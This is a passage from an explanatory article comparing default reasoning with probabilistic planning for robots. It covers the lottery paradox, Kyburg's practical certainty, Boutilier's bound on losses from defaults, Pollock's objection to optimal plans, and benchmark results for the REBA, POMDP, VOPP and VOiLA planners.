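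Real probabilities do not remove the difficulty, because the probability for each rule does not determine the probability when both rules apply. Suppose 80 percent of corridor doors are open, but only 10 percent of doors in the old wing. Pollock (2013) points out in *Publications* that the laws of probability then allow any value from 0 to 1 for corridor doors in the old wing. To get a single value, the designer needs an assumption. For example, if half of all doors are open, and being in a corridor is independent of being in the old wing among open doors and among closed doors, the probability is 0.31. Pollock argued that presuming independence is reasonable when nothing suggests otherwise. The missing probability would then itself be a defeasible conclusion.

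### Accepting whatever is probable enough

A planner can also store probabilities but treat a statement as true once its probability passes a threshold. This leads to the *lottery paradox*. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket loses with probability 0.999. A planner with a threshold of 0.99 accepts that ticket 1 loses, that ticket 2 loses, and so on. If it also accepts whatever follows from these statements together, it must accept that no ticket wins, which contradicts the fact that one does. A higher threshold doesn't help, because a larger lottery produces the same contradiction.

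Robots can face the same problem. Suppose the caretaker reports that exactly one of a building's 200 doors is locked, but not which one. Each door is then unlocked with probability 0.995.

| Method | What the robot concludes | Effect on its route |
|---|---|---|
| Default logic, skeptical | Nothing about any particular door | It cannot rely on any door |
| Default logic, one extension | One arbitrary door is locked and the other 199 are open | It avoids a door that is almost certainly open and trusts all the others |
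| Threshold, with accepted statements combined | All 200 doors are open | Its beliefs contradict the caretaker's report |
| Probabilities | A route through k doors is blocked with probability k/200 | It can weigh this risk against the length of the route |

Kyburg (1989), in *Evidential and Practical Certainty*, kept the threshold but gave up combining accepted statements freely. His own 1961 book had given rise to the paradox. His system has an *evidential corpus* of data and statistics that nobody expects to question in the current context, and a *practical corpus* of every statement that is probable enough given that evidence. Whatever follows from a single accepted statement is also acceptable, but when two statements are each accepted, their conjunction may not be. To rely on an argument, he wrote, "we demand also that the conjunction of the premises be acceptable".

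If the robot relies only on routes that are clear with probability at least 0.98, it can use a route through three doors (0.985) but not one through five (0.975).

Default reasoning follows from this system without separate default rules. If nearly all birds fly and Tweety is a bird, "Tweety flies" enters the practical corpus. It is removed when the evidence shows that Tweety is an emu. Measurements work the same way. If a method's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the reading is 23.40, the reasoner can take it as practically certain that the length is between 23.25 and 23.55, three standard deviations either way. Someone building a bridge would take this range as given.

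Kyburg didn't think most everyday defaults were reliable enough to count as practical certainties. Before betting that a particular bird can fly, he wrote, "I would have to know what odds I was being offered". For such decisions he wanted probability ranges no narrower than the statistics justify. Ranges make decisions harder. If a floor is wet with a probability between 0.002 and 0.02, crossing it has an expected cost between 2 and 20, so neither crossing nor a detour with a cost of 5 is clearly better. Kyburg noted that it is easy to discard options that are worse throughout the range, but that it is unclear how to choose among the rest.

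He also left open how to set the threshold. For a single decision, the cost comparison above gives a threshold of 0.995, so the robot may treat the floor as dry if the probability that it is dry is higher than that. But this threshold depends on the consequences, so a robot could accept that a floor is dry when carrying paper but not when carrying glass.

### A limit on what defaults can cost

Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, described how a robot could choose actions without using numbers. His logic ranks possible situations by how normal they are and, separately, by how much the user prefers them. Preferences, like default rules, can have exceptions. For example, a user may prefer coffee, but tea if the coffee urn is empty, and coffee even then if it is late at night. The robot first draws default conclusions about everything it can't influence, then chooses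 the best action as if those conclusions were certain.

He illustrated the weakness of this method with the example of crossing a freeway. By default, someone who runs across arrives safely, and running is five minutes faster than using the crosswalk. The method therefore recommends running.

He also calculated how much a robot can lose in this way. Let ε be the probability that the default conclusions are wrong, and Δ the difference in value between the best and the worst outcome. Compared with the best possible decision, the robot loses at most ε × Δ on average. If its conclusions are right, it has chosen the best action, and if they are wrong, it can lose no more than Δ. Its choice is guaranteed to be at least as good as any other if

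δ × (1 − ε) ≥ ε × Δ

where δ is the smallest difference in value that the ranking distinguishes. Applied to the examples above, this gives:

| | Searching two rooms | Wet floor, a fall costs 1,000 | Wet floor, a fall costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Δ | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| δ | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Largest possible average loss, ε × Δ | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Actual average loss | 1.6 | 5 | 0 |
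| Is the default choice guaranteed? | No (1.4 < 3) | No (4.95 < 10) | Yes (4.95 > 1) |

A designer can use this test with rough estimates instead of a full probabilistic model, but it covers only one decision. A robot that loses 5 each time it crosses the corridor loses 1,000 over 200 crossings.

Sometimes the robot doesn't even have a default. For this case Boutilier described a *cautious* strategy, which picks the action with the best worst outcome, and an *optimistic* one, which picks the action with the best possible outcome. In the corridor example, a cautious robot always takes the detour, however rarely the floor is wet, and an optimistic one always crosses, however bad a fall would be. He thought caution suited games against an opponent and optimism suited situations that a cooperative partner controls. Nature is neither an opponent nor a partner, so he suggested using the best outcome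 to choose between actions whose worst outcomes are equal. In the two-room search, the worst case is 12 minutes in either order, but starting with B can take as little as 2 minutes, so the robot would start with B, which is also better on average.

### When nobody has the numbers

The main argument for defaults is still the one McCarthy and Hayes made, that the numbers often don't exist. Boutilier noted that working out a user's preferences numerically can take at least as many questions as there are possible situations. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of situations, so ten facts can require at least 1,024 questions. A complete set of probabilities for 30 such facts has more than a billion entries, and Pollock considered it unrealistic to assume that a robot has one for a problem of real-world complexity.

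Exact probabilities are often unnecessary. In the two-room search, every probability below five in six for room A leads to the same search order, so a designer who knows only that the object is in room A "about two times in three" can choose correctly. For the corridor, the designer only needs to know whether the chance of a wet floor is above or below 0.005.

A robot needs a lot of experience to confirm that a risk is below the limit, because it tends to encounter rare exceptions late. It would need about 600 dry crossings to be reasonably confident. For rare but serious failures, a designer therefore has to use records from many robots or require a check.

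### Pollock's objection to the best plan

Even with all the numbers, Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, denied that a robot should look for the plan with the highest expected value, meaning the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. His argument runs as follows:

1. Classical decision theory rates actions one at a time, but actions affect each other. Suppose someone has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. Among single trips, carrying both loads at once may be the best, even though it could damage the springs. Two trips may be better still, so the agent has to compare plans.
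2. A plan can almost always grow. An office robot has to deliver a document to either office 1 or office 2, and office 1 is the better choice. But delivering it to office 2 and then recharging the battery is worth more than only delivering it to office 1. Delivering it to office 1 and then recharging is worth more again.
3. Nearly every plan therefore has a competitor with a higher expected value. A robot that adopted only plans without a better competitor would adopt none.
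4. A plan for the robot's entire future couldn't grow, but nobody could compute one. An agent that distinguishes only 300 yes-or-no facts would need instructions for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰.

Pollock proposed *locally global planning* instead. The robot merges all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a *master plan*. It makes a change if that raises the master plan's expected value, and keeps looking for improvements for as long as it runs. When a robot truck finds a cheaper filling station, for example, it adds a plan to fill up there and deletes the old one in a single change. The robot presumes that a new plan adds its own value to the master plan, and withdraws this presumption if it discovers that the plans interfere.

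The robot still needs probabilities under this argument, because it compares expected values. On the corridor floor, it would switch to the detour as soon as it considered that route. The argument is also weaker for simple robots. Pollock conceded that a mail-delivery robot with a narrow range of tasks might well search for the best plan, and a robot that fetches books is similar. Many probabilistic planners also avoid the second step by comparing possible next actions according to the total reward each is likely to lead to. The value of recharging the battery then includes its benefit for both offices.

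### REBA against probabilistic planners

Sridharan and colleagues compared REBA with a POMDP planner that used the full cell-by-cell description of the building and no defaults. They also tested a version of that planner whose initial belief included probabilities for the defaults, such as 0.9 for textbooks being in the library.

| Test | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: REBA and the POMDP planner without defaults | 1,000 per data point | REBA succeeded more often and needed fewer actions as the number of cells grew |
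| Simulation: REBA with and without its defaults | 10,000 per data point | Defaults significantly reduced the number of actions |
| Simulation: POMDP planner with default probabilities, all objects in their normal places | Not stated | The higher the probability, the more often it succeeded and the fewer actions it took |
| The same planner, no objects in their normal places | Not stated | The higher the probability, the less often it succeeded and the more actions it took |
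| Peoplebot robot in a computer science building | 15 pairs | The POMDP planner took 1.64 times as long as REBA |
| Turtlebot robot in three rooms | 15 pairs | The POMDP planner took 2.3 times as long as REBA |

The version of REBA without defaults searched the nearest place first. In each pair of robot trials, both systems had the same target, starting point and object locations. REBA's advantage was statistically significant on both robots. Peoplebot held out its gripper and asked someone to put the object in it, and Turtlebot, which has no arm, asked people to place objects on top of it, so the times reflect searching and travelling, not grasping.

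In one Turtlebot trial, someone gave the robot a bag of chocolates instead of crisps. After learning of the mistake, REBA attributed it to human error and sent the robot back for the right bag.

The POMDP planner with default probabilities performed nearly as well as REBA when those probabilities were accurate. This suggests that REBA's advantage doesn't come from its rules being better than accurate probabilities. Sridharan and colleagues argue that accurate probabilities take a lot of time and effort to obtain, and may change.

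The tests with no objects in their normal places call for caution, because REBA's defaults would also have been wrong there and the graphs for these tests cover only the POMDP planner. When a default fails, REBA drops it outright, while a POMDP planner only lowers its probability, so an overconfident starting probability does more harm than a moderate one. If a POMDP planner starts with a probability of 0.99 that a book is in the library, and its camera misses a book one time in five, it still gives the library a probability of 0.80 after two failed searches. With a starting probability of 0.9, it would give the library 0.26.

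The trials also have limits that favour REBA. On the physical robots, the researchers compared it only with the planner without defaults, so the times don't show how much of the gain came from knowing where things normally are and how much from dividing the problem into small parts. The POMDP planner also had too little computing power for the task. In simulation, it had a fixed time to compute its policy and could take at most 50 actions. With 15 rooms of four cells each and one object, there are 60 × 60 + 60 = 3,660 states, while the best solvers of the time could handle a few hundred. The researchers had to split its POMDP into a hierarchy of smaller ones to run it in the 15-room building at all. The factors of 1.64 and 2.3 therefore describe REBA's lead over the solvers of 2018, not current ones.

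### How hard POMDPs are, and what solvers manage

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that finding the best policy for a POMDP with a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore at least as hard as reasoning in propositional default logic. When the number of steps is unlimited and rewards are only yes-or-no, Sridharan and colleagues place the problem in EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

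An exact solver works backwards from the last step. For each action, it enumerates every way of assigning one of its stored follow-up policies to each possible observation. With 100 stored policies and five possible observations, there are 100⁵ (ten billion) combinations per action. Approximate solvers reduce the work by computing good policies only for a sample of belief states.

Removing irrelevant facts, as REBA does for each step of a plan, helps even more. If only two of 100 yes-or-no facts are relevant, removing the rest cuts the number of states from 2¹⁰⁰ to four.

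The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty, however. Pollock described a puzzle with 300 blocks on a table, each greasy with probability 0.5. Pressing a block's button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the block, which earns $100 if it succeeds. The arm always succeeds with a clean block and one time in ten with a greasy one. There are 300 turns, and between turns the player can pay $1 to see which blocks are left. Everyone he asked quickly found the best plan, which is to press each button once and never look. This earns $15,900 on average. As a POMDP, the puzzle has more than 10⁷⁴⁴ reachable belief states, and none of the planners he surveyed could solve it.

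*Online* planners start from the current belief rather than computing a policy for every belief state. They simulate many possible futures, choose the next action, and repeat this after each observation. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) presents VOPP, an online planner that runs entirely on a graphics processor. Earlier parallel planners repeatedly had to stop and coordinate their simulations to pick the best action. VOPP draws actions at random, favouring those that have done well so far, and calculates the value of a belief with a formula, so it can run up to 60,000 simulations at once.

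In one test, a robot had to cross a 13 × 13 grid without knowing where all the obstacles were or which of two gates was open. The problem has 169 × 2¹²⁴ states, or about 4 × 10³⁹. On a laptop, over 200 trials, the results were:

| Planner | Reached the goal | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| VOPP | 94 percent | 19.8 |
| HyP-DESPOT, an earlier parallel planner | 77 percent | 26.8 |
| DESPOT | 75 percent | 27.9 |
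| POMCP | 21 percent | 53.3 |

With 0.01 seconds per step, VOPP earned about as much reward as DESPOT did with one second. In another simulation, a robot had to cross a hall of 300 people and infer from their movements who was shy and who was curious. It reached the other side in all 250 trials.

Graphics processors are less suitable when the simulated futures differ a lot. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) explains that these processors must then work through the different branches one after another, which wastes capacity. Its planner for real-time driving runs on ordinary processors instead.

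Computing time is thus a weaker reason to use defaults than it was in 2018, at least for problems of this kind. But someone still has to supply the possible states, the probabilities and the rewards. VOPP can't plan for a fallen ceiling tile if its model has no such state, and a default theory that leaves out fallen tiles can't either.

### Learned models and learned policies

A robot can learn some of the probabilities. In *VOiLA*, Hoerger, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict what actions do and what the sensors will report, using 50,000 simulated steps in which the robot acted at random. VOPP then planned with these predictions. The combined system, VOiLA, controlled a four-legged robot that had to find a jerry can hidden behind one of two cardboard boxes in a small room. The robot succeeded in all ten runs, although the networks had been trained only on simulated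 data.

They also compared VOiLA with two reinforcement learning methods, DreamerV3 and RSAC-D. These learn a policy by trial and error and then act without planning, which takes a hundredth of a second per step instead of a full second. A simulated robot had to get past two walls that could stand in any of five layouts. All the methods trained only on layouts 1 and 2. The table gives the percentage of successful runs out of 50:

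| Method and training steps | Layout 1 (trained) | Layout 3 (new) | Layout 4 (new) | Layout 5 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOiLA, 50,000 | 94 | 98 | 84 | 88 |
| DreamerV3, 2.6 million | 88 | 0 | 54 | 44 |
| RSAC-D, 2.6 million | 96 | 0 | 46 | 38 |

The gap was in the north in both training layouts but in the south in layout 3. The learned policies had in effect acquired the default that the gap is in the north, but had no way to withdraw it. RSAC-D did worse in layouts 4 and 5 after 2.6 million training steps than after 600,000, because it had learned to cut the corner more closely and the gaps there were narrower than in training.

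The comparison somewhat favors VOiLA, because its model included all five layouts as possibilities from the start. Its success depended partly on the designers having thought of them, just as a default theory depends on its designers having thought of the right exceptions. The result also concerns policies trained for a single task and may not apply to large models trained on data from many robots.

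### Conditions that favour each method

| Condition | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake is cheap and the robot soon notices it | Default rules | Looking in the wrong room costs only a short walk |
| A mistake is expensive or permanent | Probabilities, or a compulsory check | A presumption that is right 99 times in 100 can still cost more than a detour |
| The options differ greatly in cost | Probabilities | The most likely room may be the wrong one to search first |
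| Nobody can estimate the frequencies, even roughly | Default rules, with caution where the stakes are high | Invented numbers can be worse than none, especially if they are overconfident |
| The frequencies are stable and the robot can measure them | Probabilities | With accurate numbers, a POMDP planner came close to REBA |
| A plan relies on many presumptions at once | Probabilities | Each presumption may be acceptable when all of them together are not |
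| The sensors often make mistakes | Probabilities | The robot can weigh another look against moving on |
| The domain is large, but each step involves only a small part of it | Default rules to select the part, probabilities within it | This keeps the POMDP small, as in REBA |
| People have to inspect and correct the robot's assumptions | Default rules | They can read a rule and add an exception to it |
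| The robot must react within milliseconds, in conditions like those in training | A learned policy | It acts without planning, but may fail completely in a new layout |
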